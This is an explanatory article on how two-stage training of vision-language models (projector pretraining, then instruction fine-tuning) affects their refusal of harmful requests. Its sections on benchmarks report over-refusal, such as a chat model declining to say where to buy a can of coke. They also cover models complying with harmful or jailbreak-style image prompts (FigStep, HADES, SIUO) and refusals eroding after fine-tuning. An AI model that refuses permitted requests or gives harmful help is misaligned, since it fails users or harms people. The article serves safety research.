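# Two-stage training of vision-language models and its effect on safety

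## What is a vision-language model, and what counts as safe behaviour?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. Developers usually build them from parts that are already trained. Many attach a network that processes images to an existing language model, then train the combination in two stages, first on images with captions and then on questions and answers about images. Research papers also call VLMs large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs).

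The language model at the start of this process has often been trained to refuse harmful requests. The finished VLM can fail to refuse them for two reasons. The later training may change the language model so that it no longer refuses, which researchers call forgetting. Or the language model may still be able to refuse, but a request that comes with an image doesn't trigger the refusal. To tell these apart, we need to know something about the parts of a VLM and what a safety test counts.

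### The language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". To write an answer, the model picks a next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A safety-trained model refuses a harmful request in the same way. It gives a high probability to openings such as "I'm sorry", then continues the refusal token by token.

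The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, which lets a position in the text draw on earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. The vector a layer produces for a position is called a hidden state. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the final position.

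The weights are the numbers that define these steps. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The model computes new hidden states for every input, so an image can change them without changing the weights.

### Adding an image

A VLM of the common design adds two parts to the language model. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a grid of vectors. Vo describes the usual method, in which the encoder cuts the image into small squares (16 by 16 pixels, for example), makes a vector from each, and uses its layers to combine information across the squares. The projector is a much smaller network that maps those vectors into the language model's input space.

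Take a photograph of a dog on grass and the question "What animal is this?". The path through the system, in the notation of Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, is short:

1. The encoder E turns the image x into patch vectors, V = E(x).
2. The projector P maps each patch vector separately, Z = P(V).
3. The language model f receives Z followed by the embedded question q, and gives the probability of an answer a: p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)]).

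The language model processes the projected patches as if they were word vectors and still writes its answer one token at a time. The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues used a projector of about 50 million weights to connect an encoder of 417 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion, and trained only the projector.

Image vectors differ from word vectors when they enter the language model. The distance between the two kinds of vector is called the modality gap. A standard way to measure it is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the GLM-5.2 system, the gap narrowed gradually with depth. The similarity between the average image token and the average text token started at 0.02, then rose to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77.

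LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023, set the pattern for this design by joining the vision encoder CLIP to the chat model Vicuna. Llama 3.2 Vision instead feeds image information in through extra attention layers, one after every four of the language model's own, according to *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025). Some newer models are natively multimodal, meaning their developers did not add vision to a finished language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied ten VLMs and classed six as adapted from a language model and four as native. The question of whether earlier safety training survives applies most directly to adapted models.

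### How a chat model learns to refuse

The simplest method is to show the model examples. Developers pair harmful requests with written refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary questions and answers, and train the model to reproduce the responses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training reduces as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (error on refusals to harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on answers to harmless requests)

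The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A larger value puts more emphasis on safety but may make the model less useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that when refusals make up about 5% of the training pairs, that is often enough for the model to respond safely to roughly 95% of harmful prompts.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of single example answers. For each request, the training data contain two responses, one of which people or another model have marked as better. For example, a clear refusal might be marked as better than a set of harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a scoring model on these comparisons, then train the chat model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for diverging far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation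 (DPO) needs no scoring model and instead raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a fixed copy of the starting model as the reference. Many chat models go through both example-based and preference training.

With both methods, refusals depend on the same weights that produce every other answer, and perhaps on only a few of them, rather than on a separate filter. Li, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, that were especially important for refusing harmful text. When they held those neurons at the values typical of safe requests, the refusal rate fell by 9 to 33 percentage points.

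### Which weights later training can change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the part of the model being trained, while frozen weights stay fixed. The recipe for LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, uses both. Its first stage trains only the projector, and its second trains the projector and the language model. The vision encoder stays frozen throughout. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) follows this recipe.

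Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between these. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many. LoRA is usually chosen to save memory. It does not by itself protect refusals, since the model's behaviour depends on the sum W + BA, but removing BA restores the original model exactly.

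Freezing the language model's weights gives a firmer guarantee. For requests without an image, the computation is the same as before and so are the refusals, so new failures can occur only when a request includes an image.

### Four properties under one word

"Safety" has several meanings in this literature. The simplest is that a model refuses direct requests for harmful help. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as fulfilling an unsafe request if it gives substantial help, even if it opens with an apology or a warning, and counts every other response as a refusal.

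A model should also resist jailbreaks, which are adversarial prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model does not refuse it. It should answer harmless requests, even those that sound alarming; refusing them is called over-refusal. And it should be truthful. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats confident false statements mainly as a reliability problem, because they can occur without an attacker.

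A model can become more truthful without refusing more harmful requests. In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama 2 model on instructions about images and found that it beat the safety-trained Llama 2 chat model on text tests of truthfulness and ethics. These results don't show that the model would refuse a harmful request.

### Counting refusals and harmful answers

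Two fractions carry most of the evidence:

- Attack success rate (ASR) = harmful answers ÷ harmful test prompts
- Refusal rate = refusals ÷ test prompts of a given kind

A high refusal rate is good on harmful prompts and bad on harmless ones, where it measures over-refusal. On harmful prompts, the refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. For instance, a model asked how to screen job applicants by race might explain how to prevent discrimination. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, used a separate label for such neutral responses. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts, refuses 60, answers 25 harmlessly and gives harmful help on 15. Its refusal rate is 60% and its ASR is 15%. A person or, more often, another model judges each response, and the choice of judge can change the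 scores.

One fraction is not enough to measure safe behaviour, because a model can refuse harmless requests as well as comply with unsafe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested for both. When asked where to buy a can of coke, a Llama 2 chat model declined to help with obtaining illegal drugs. The model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its original system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and 14% without it, though the weights were identical. An early Mistral model fully refused under 1% of the harmless prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests in the test.

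Training on images can make a model refuse fewer harmless requests but also comply with more harmful ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues put the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model through both training stages and tested it on text before and after. Its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, a large improvement, but its attack success rate (ASR) on harmful text prompts rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Testing on XSTest's harmless prompts alone would have made the new model look better than the original.

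This trade-off does not hold for all models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured 21 language models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On one set of prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B had 0.80% over-refusal and 0.16% harmful compliance, while Airavata-7B was worse on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. A developer can therefore hope for a model that tells harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, though this is harder than making an existing model more or less willing to refuse.

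Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, separate the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

separation d′ = z(H) − z(F), and threshold c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

A higher d′ means better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, and a lower c means more refusals overall. In the text-only tests, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones, while Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% and 4.5%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for Qwen and 2.4 for Gemma, and Gemma also has the higher c. Gemma therefore refuses less often overall but distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, although Qwen looks safer on the harmful requests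 alone.

### What the main benchmarks contain

Safety benchmarks differ in whether they use images at all, and in where the harm lies.

| Benchmark | Input | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Text | Direct unsafe requests across 44 topics |
| WildJailbreak | Text | Direct and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless |
| MM-SafetyBench | Image and text | Mildly worded questions with images that carry the unsafe subject |
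| FigStep | Image and text | Harmless text with an image of harmful writing |
| HADES | Image and text | Harmless text with harmful, computer-generated images |
| SIUO | Image and text | Combined harm: each input is harmless alone |
| XSTest | Text | Harmless prompts that look harmful, with unsafe counterparts |

SORRY-Bench has 440 basic requests, ten per topic. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which is mainly a training collection. WildJailbreak's test sets hold 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 210 disguised harmless ones, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, with 200 unsafe ones as contrasts. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) has a counterpart about killing a person.

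*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced SIUO, sorts image benchmarks by whether the text and the image are each significantly harmful. It classes MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and HADES as harmless text with a harmful image. SIUO's 269 cases pair harmless text with a harmless image, and the danger is apparent only when the two are considered together. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories and classifies SIUO, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep the same way. A model could do well in one category and poorly in another, because reading a harmful image and inferring harm from a combination of harmless inputs are different tasks.

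The word "harmful" also covers a wide range of content. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) has 5,040 image-question pairs in 13 scenarios. Some scenarios concern fraud or physical harm, but others, as listed in *SGM* (2025), concern legal opinions, financial advice and government decisions. Xie and colleagues note that some developers would let a model give legal advice and others would not. An ASR averaged over all 13 scenarios therefore mixes failures that nearly everyone would call dangerous with answers that some developers would allow.

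## What does image-text pretraining teach?

Image-text pretraining, the first stage, trains a vision-language model on captioned images. The LLaVA recipe trains only the projector in this stage, so the language model refuses the same text-only requests as before.

### The caption data

Liu, Li and colleagues (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) selected 595,000 image-caption pairs for the original LLaVA from CC3M, a large dataset of captioned web images. They wanted to cover many concepts without training on the whole dataset. They extracted the noun phrases from every caption, ignored phrases that occurred fewer than three times, then added the captions containing each remaining phrase, starting with the rarest of those left. If a phrase appeared in more than 100 captions, they kept a random 100.

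Each image-caption pair becomes a single-turn conversation. The user's message contains the image and a request such as "Describe the image concisely", chosen at random from eleven equivalent phrasings. The target answer is the original caption.

LLaVA-1.5 uses 558,000 image-text pairs from three web collections, with captions generated by BLIP, an older captioning model. This has become a standard dataset, and *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi et al., 2026) uses it for most of its experiments. Other developers have used far more data. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, lists 129 million pairs for BLIP-2 and 1.4 billion for Qwen-VL.

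### The loss

The projector starts with random weights, so at first the language model can make nothing of its output. Training adjusts those weights to make the correct captions more probable. The quantity it reduces is

L(W) = −log p(c | x, q) = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | Z, q, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁), where Z = P(E(x)) and i runs from 1 to N.

- x, E, P and Z are, as before, the image, the encoder, the projector and the projected image vectors, or image tokens.
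- q is the request to describe the image.
- W stands for the projector's weights, the only numbers that change. The encoder and the language model stay frozen.
- c is the caption, made up of the tokens c₁ to c_N.
- p is the probability that the frozen language model gives, and log is the natural logarithm.

Some papers leave out q, since it carries almost no information. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) writes the loss as a single term for the whole caption, while *V-GIFT* (2026) writes it as a sum over the caption's tokens. The two are equal, because the probability of a caption is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

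Suppose the caption is "dog on green grass", with one token per word, and the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.04, so the loss is −log 0.04, or about 3.2. If training raises the probabilities to 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is about 0.20 and the loss falls to 1.6.

The training software calculates how to change each projector weight by working backwards from the loss through every layer of the language model. This calculation uses the language model's weights but doesn't alter them, so the projector has to produce vectors from which this particular model can already predict the caption. Liu and colleagues describe the stage as "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM".

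Image-text pretraining is short. Gröger and colleagues, following the LLaVA-1.5 settings, made one pass over the 558,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 2,200 weight updates. Liu and colleagues report that pretraining LLaVA-1.5 took about six hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with about 20 hours for instruction fine-tuning.

### How many tokens and how many weights

LLaVA-1.5 resizes each image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 336 ÷ 14 = 24, the image becomes 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and each patch becomes one image token. With a short question of perhaps ten or twenty tokens, most of the input comes from the image. The earlier LLaVA used a resolution of 224 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens at the same patch size.

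The encoder describes each patch with 1,024 numbers, and a language model of the 7-billion-weight class uses vectors of 4,096. The projector is a network of two layers that converts one into the other:

P(v) = W₂ φ(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

Here v is one patch vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of weights, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The first layer has 1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 4,198,400 weights and the second has 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 16,781,312. Together they have about 21 million weights, or 0.3% of 7 billion.

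The original LLaVA used a single matrix to map image patches into the language model's input space. Liu and colleagues found that using two layers instead of one modestly raised the score on MME, a test of visual perception, from 1,324 to 1,355. Both versions map each patch separately, so any reasoning about how patches relate to each other has to happen in the encoder or the language model.

### Other ways to connect an image

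BLIP-2 puts a small transformer, the Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has a fixed number of learned query vectors, which draw information from the image through attention. With 32 queries, for instance, the language model receives 32 vectors instead of 576. Vo notes that this training updates only the Q-Former and a linear layer after it.

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes how the Q-Former is trained in two steps. Before it is connected to the language model, it trains on three tasks: bringing the vectors of matching images and captions closer together, judging whether an image and a caption match, and writing captions. It is then attached to the frozen language model and trained on captioning alone, as in LLaVA. Even when later fine-tuning the system on questions about images, *BLIP-2* (2023) updated the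 Q-Former and the image encoder but kept the language model frozen.

MiniGPT-4 connects BLIP-2's pretrained vision encoder and Q-Former to Vicuna through a single linear layer. Its image-text training changes only that layer (*MiniGPT-4*, 2023).

Flamingo, from 2022, adds cross-attention layers to the language model, as Llama 3.2 Vision does. Positions in the text use these layers to look up image information, so no image tokens are placed in the text sequence. A learned gate on each new layer controls how much image information gets through. The language model stays frozen. *Flamingo* (2022) reports 1.8 billion new weights for a language model of 7 billion and 10 billion for one of 70 billion, plus about 200 million in a module that condenses the image. A system with a "frozen language model" can therefore have 0.3% new weights or more than 25%.

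Some recent systems combine these approaches in longer training schedules. In *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Mahajan, Le and colleagues (2025) added cross-attention to a Llama model with about a billion weights and trained it in four stages. They kept the language model's original layers frozen until the last stage.

### A rough fit between image and text

The loss rewards vectors that help the language model name what is visible. Experiments by Gröger and colleagues suggest that the projector learns a much rougher mapping than a dictionary, which would place a patch showing a dog close to the word "dog".

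Researchers varied the number of captions in stage one, gave every model the same instruction fine-tuning afterwards, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. With a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, 10 to 20% of the 558,000 captions produced most of the benefit, and scores levelled off at 30 to 40%. A different set of 1.2 million captions did no better. Stage one improved scores most on questions that involve reading text or charts.

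They also trained two projectors on different caption sets from the same random starting weights, then averaged their weights. The averaged projector scored higher overall than either original. If only one precise mapping worked, averaging should have lowered the score. Many different projectors work, but an average of two good ones may not. When two projectors started from different random weights, each had a captioning score of about 80, but averaging their weights gave a projector that scored 0.7.

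Their last test did away with captions. They built a projector from summary statistics alone, so that the image vectors as a group would have roughly the same average and spread as the language model's word vectors. The calculation sets W₂ to the identity matrix, b₂ to zero, and

W₁ = U_t · diag(σ_t / σ_s) · U_sᵀ and b₁ = μ_t − W₁μ_s.

The subscript s marks the image side and t the text side. μ is the average vector, the columns of U are the 512 directions in which the vectors vary most, and σ is how much they vary along each. The formula matches the direction in which images vary most with the direction in which words vary most, then the second with the second, and so on. Nothing in the formula links a picture of a dog to the word "dog". The calculation needs about 1,000 images without captions and takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card.

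After instruction fine-tuning, models that began with this projector scored between 96% and 106% of what conventionally trained models did. A large part of stage one's contribution to the finished model is therefore to put image vectors in a range that the language model can process. Instruction fine-tuning can then teach the model much of what it needs to name what images show. However, these scores were all measured after instruction fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence of how well a model describes images after stage one alone.

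The hidden states of finished models also suggest that images and text are only loosely matched. Mahajan and colleagues compared the last-layer hidden states of images and texts in correct and random pairs. In MobileVLM-V2, the cosine similarity was about 0.96 to 0.98 for both kinds of pair. In ConvLLaVA, it centred on about 0.5 for correct pairs and 0.2 to 0.3 for random ones, with considerable overlap. High similarity between image and text vectors, such as the 0.91 late in the GLM-5.2 system, therefore doesn't show that a model has matched the content of an image to the right words. Last-layer hidden states mainly serve to predict the next token, so comparing them is an imperfect test of what a model has recognised.

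Much of the knowledge in a VLM comes from components trained before stage one. LLaVA could identify Elon Musk in a photograph, although Liu and colleagues found that he never appeared in the data for either stage. They suggest that the vision encoder had been trained on pictures of him earlier. The projector only had to convert that information into a form the language model could use.

### What captions leave out

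A model trained only through stage one is a poor assistant. Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA 90 questions about 30 images and had GPT-4 rate the answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4 that received written descriptions of the images. The full model scored 85.1, while the model without instruction fine-tuning scored 21.5. The gap was wider on questions that required reasoning, where the full model scored 96.5 and the other scored 18.5.

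The language model keeps its ability to follow instructions because stage one does not change its weights. In an example from the LLaVA-1.5 work, Liu and colleagues asked a model that had completed only stage one about the colour of a man's shirt. It replied with a full sentence, but when the question also asked for a single word or phrase, it replied "Yellow." This is only one example, but it shows that the model can still follow some instructions.

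A more likely reason for the low score is that every training example pairs an image with a short description. The projector may learn to produce vectors that lead to a short description, whatever the question. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem in InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2 that trains only the Q-Former on instructions. When asked whether an image was unusual and to explain in detail, the model answered "yes". They argue that the image tokens in such a system must control the answer's length, and that the Q-Former may be too small to do this well.

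Better data can fix much of this without changing the language model. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, reports that training only LLaVA's linear layer on instruction data was enough for a chat demonstration, though it took longer.

Captions don't teach a model to refuse, either. Every example in LLaVA's stage-one data pairs a request for a description with a description, so the projector never trains on a harmful request or a refusal. If the model refuses a harmful request about an image after this stage, that comes from the language model's earlier training. Stage one may even make refusals less likely, since Yang and colleagues found that the modality gap arises during this stage and that models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers.

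### Whether developers can skip the stage

The earliest evidence supported keeping image-text pretraining, the first stage. When Liu and colleagues skipped it and trained LLaVA directly on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.8%.

In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. They reproduced LLaVA-1.5, then trained a version that skipped image-text pretraining and began instruction fine-tuning with a random projector. Across twelve benchmarks, the single-stage version did slightly better (p = 0.006) and took 20 to 25% less compute to train. The results may differ because of the amount of fine-tuning data. ScienceQA has about 12,700 training questions, while Karamcheti and colleagues used 665,000 instruction examples, which gives a random projector a much better chance to catch up with a pretrained one.

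Gröger and colleagues compare more models, all trained on the same 665,000 instruction examples. Their scores are averages over 16 benchmarks.

| Language model and encoder | Projector trained on captions | Stage one skipped | Projector from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, CLIP | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, SigLIP | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLIP | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
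| Llama 3.2 1B, CLIP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CLIP | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CLIP | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B, CLIP | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 |

Skipping the stage barely lowered scores for three of the pairs, but lowered them by 3 to 4 points for another three and by 8.5 points for Vicuna with the SigLIP encoder. For that pair, the score on questions about scanned documents dropped from 25.3 to 8.9. Gaps of a point or less mean little here, because Llama 3.1's score without the stage is 50.4 in this comparison and 51.4 in another by the same researchers.

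The top row is hard to reconcile with *Prismatic VLMs*. Both studies used the same encoder, language model and training data, but one found a small gain from skipping the stage and the other a loss of 3 points. They used different code and benchmarks, and it isn't clear which difference matters. For a developer who wants to reduce training compute, starting from the statistical projector is safer than starting from a random one. On Vicuna with CLIP, the statistical projector needed further training on only about 4,000 captions to match the result of training on the full 558,000.

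Without image-text pretraining, the language model's weights can change throughout training, including the early period when the projector's output is close to noise. Neither group measured whether this weakens refusals more than the two-stage recipe does, and the question remains open.

### Captions for the whole model

Some developers have instead extended image-text training. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) starts with the usual projector training on 558,000 pairs. A middle stage then trains every part of the model, including the language model, on 85 million images with captions from a strong captioning model, before instruction fine-tuning. The middle stage took 3.7 days on 128 A800 processors, or about 11,400 processor-hours, compared with about 48 for stage one of LLaVA-1.5.

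The developers compared models with no middle stage, with 4 million pairs and with the full 85 million, and scores on all ten benchmarks rose with the amount of data. This is compatible with the finding that the benefit of projector training levels off at roughly 200,000 captions, because a projector with 21 million weights has little room to store new knowledge, whereas a whole model has plenty. Adding knowledge is the stated purpose of the middle stage.

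Training the encoder may also depend on this much data. When Karamcheti and colleagues unfroze the encoder in the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, performance fell significantly, most of all on tasks that require locating objects. They name the limited scale and diversity of their data as one possible cause.

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 has a middle stage of image-text pretraining that changes the language model's weights. The model trains on 85 million captions in this stage before it sees any instruction about an image, so it could start refusing fewer harmful requests at this point. Its benchmarks cover visual questions, reasoning, counting and document reading, none of which would show whether this happened.

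## What does instruction fine-tuning add?

Instruction fine-tuning, the second stage, trains the model on questions and answers about images. In LLaVA's training, this is the first stage that changes the language model's weights, and so the first that could make it lose its learned tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### How a text-only model wrote the data

When Liu and colleagues built LLaVA, few datasets of instructions about images existed, so they had GPT-4 write one. They took photographs from COCO, a public collection with captions and labelled objects. They used GPT-4 as a text-only model, so for each photograph they gave it the captions and a list of bounding boxes instead of the image. Each box consists of an object's name and four numbers for its left, top, right and bottom edges, as fractions of the image's width and height. For example, "car: [0.261, 0.101, 0.787, 0.626]" describes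 a car that spans about half the image's width and half its height.

From this text GPT-4 wrote 158,000 examples about roughly 80,000 images:

- 58,000 conversations, with questions about what objects are present, how many there are, where they are and what is happening.
- 23,000 detailed descriptions, each in reply to one of 16 phrasings of the same request.
- 77,000 reasoning examples, where the answer needs several steps of argument.

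People wrote only a few examples of each type. The prompt contained these examples for GPT-4 to imitate, along with an instruction to answer as if it were looking at the image.

### One training example

One photograph shows people loading luggage into a car in an underground car park. GPT-4's conversation about it has three questions. In slightly shortened form, they are:

| Question, which the model receives | Answer, which it learns to produce |
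|---|---|
| What type of vehicle is this? | The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV). |
| Where is it parked? | In an underground parking area, likely a public garage. |
| What are the people doing? | Trying to fit all their luggage into the SUV, likely before a trip. |

GPT-4 wrote two more examples about this photograph. One is a three-paragraph description. The other is a question about what challenges the people face, with an answer that covers fitting in the bags, leaving room for the passengers and keeping the driver's view clear.

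The description also shows a weakness of the method. The list of boxes for this photograph has a backpack and a suitcase at almost identical coordinates, so it probably names one bag twice. GPT-4, which could not check the picture, counted both and wrote that there were two backpacks and two suitcases. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argues that data written from text descriptions limits how much fine visual detail a model can learn. The paper introduces a new dataset written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

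### A larger mixture

The original LLaVA did badly on tests that require one-word answers and tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues attributed this to a lack of such questions in the training data. They kept the 158,000 examples and added existing datasets, for a total of about 665,000.

| Kind of data | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's conversations, descriptions and reasoning | 158,000 | 24% |
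| Questions with answers of a word or short phrase | 244,000 | 37% |
| Questions about regions of an image | 134,000 | 20% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 66,000 | 10% |
| Text-only conversations with ChatGPT | 40,000 | 6% |
| One-sentence captions | 22,000 | 3% |

The text-only conversations come from ShareGPT, a collection of people's everyday chats with ChatGPT. In most of the other added data, each question ends with a fixed sentence specifying the form of the answer, such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

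Newer instruction datasets are far larger. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses 22 million examples, about 33 times as many as LLaVA-1.5. They include charts, code, mathematics, science and text in images. Its 8-billion-weight model scores 84.1 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, compared with 64.3 for the 7-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5. The instruction data accounts for only part of the gain, because the newer model also has a different encoder and language model and a middle training stage.

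### The loss counts only the answers

Training feeds the whole conversation through the model but measures its errors only on the answers:

L(W, φ) = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(sᵢ | Z, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

- s₁, s₂ and so on are the text tokens of the conversation, in order.
- mᵢ is 1 if token i belongs to an answer or marks the end of one, and 0 if it belongs to a question or to the system prompt.
- Z stands for the image tokens, as before.
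- W stands for the projector's weights and φ for the language model's weights. Both can change.

In the car-park example, the model uses the question about the vehicle to predict "The image features a black sport utility vehicle", but its loss doesn't depend on how well it predicts the question. The loss includes the end marker because the model has to learn when to stop. This matters for LLaVA-1.5, whose training answers range from one word to several paragraphs.

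The loss is the same kind as in image-text pretraining, apart from φ. The LLaVA-1.5 recipe makes one pass over the data in batches of 128, which takes about 5,200 weight updates. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is a fiftieth of the rate in stage one, but the updates now apply to some 7 billion weights instead of 21 million.

### Which weights move

Developers have used several versions of this stage.

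| System | Connection to the encoder | Language model | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 | Trained | All weights trained | Frozen |
| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA | Trained | Only the added matrices trained | Frozen |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former trained | Frozen | Frozen |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Trained | All weights trained | Trained |

*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 to describe similarities and differences between two images. Like full fine-tuning, LoRA can change the model's answers to text-only requests.

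Full fine-tuning gave better results than LoRA on image tasks when Tu and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat with each method on 80,000 LLaVA examples. The fully fine-tuned model scored 805 on the perception part of MME and 57.4 on captions for COCO photographs, while the LoRA model scored 710 and 43.4.

The evidence on text-only skills is mixed. Tu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning cut Vicuna's accuracy from 78.1% to 52.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 47.2% to 44.0% on MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test. With LoRA, average scores across five text tests and four models fell by only 0.17%.

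LoRA gave no such protection in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), which compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the model it was built from. MMLU accuracy fell from 48.6% for Vicuna to 36.5% with full fine-tuning and 37.5% with LoRA. The results may differ from those of Tu and colleagues because LLaVA-1.5 trains on about eight times as many examples as they used, most of them with very short answers.

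Open-ended helpfulness declined less. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares answers to general requests, Vicuna scored 62.5, the fully trained LLaVA-1.5 61.5 and the LoRA version 56.0. Lee and colleagues likewise found that Llama 2 chat was about as helpful on text after both training stages as before, although it had become much less safe. A developer who tested only the finished model's helpfulness on text could easily miss the loss of safety.

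### What the stage teaches

A model needs instruction fine-tuning to become a useful assistant, as the caption-only LLaVA's low score showed. Liu and colleagues also trained versions on parts of the 158,000 examples and compared them on the same 90 questions, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training data | Conversation questions | Description questions | Reasoning questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
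| All three types | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| No instruction fine-tuning | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

Training on conversations alone produced 52 of the 64 points gained. Adding about 9,000 descriptions and reasoning examples brought another 7 points, a large effect for so little data. A model trained without conversations still scored 81.5 on conversation questions, nearly as much as the model trained on all the data. Much of what this stage teaches therefore seems to be the general skill of answering the question asked, at a suitable length, in the manner of an assistant.

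These scores probably overstate the model's ability. GPT-4 wrote the training data, wrote the test questions by the same method and judged the answers, so a model that had picked up GPT-4's style would do well. Liu and colleagues also built a harder test from 24 varied images, including memes and sketches, with descriptions written by people. LLaVA scored 67.3 on this test and BLIP-2 scored 38.1, though the two systems differ in more than their instruction data.

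The LLaVA-1.5 experiments show how much the kind of question used in training matters. When Liu and colleagues added only VQAv2, a set of short-answer questions, to the training data, the score on MME rose from 810 to 1,197. Adding the sentence that asks for a single word or phrase to the prompts raised it to 1,324. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that nearly always says "yes" will do badly on it however well it recognises objects, so part of the gain must come from learning to say "no".

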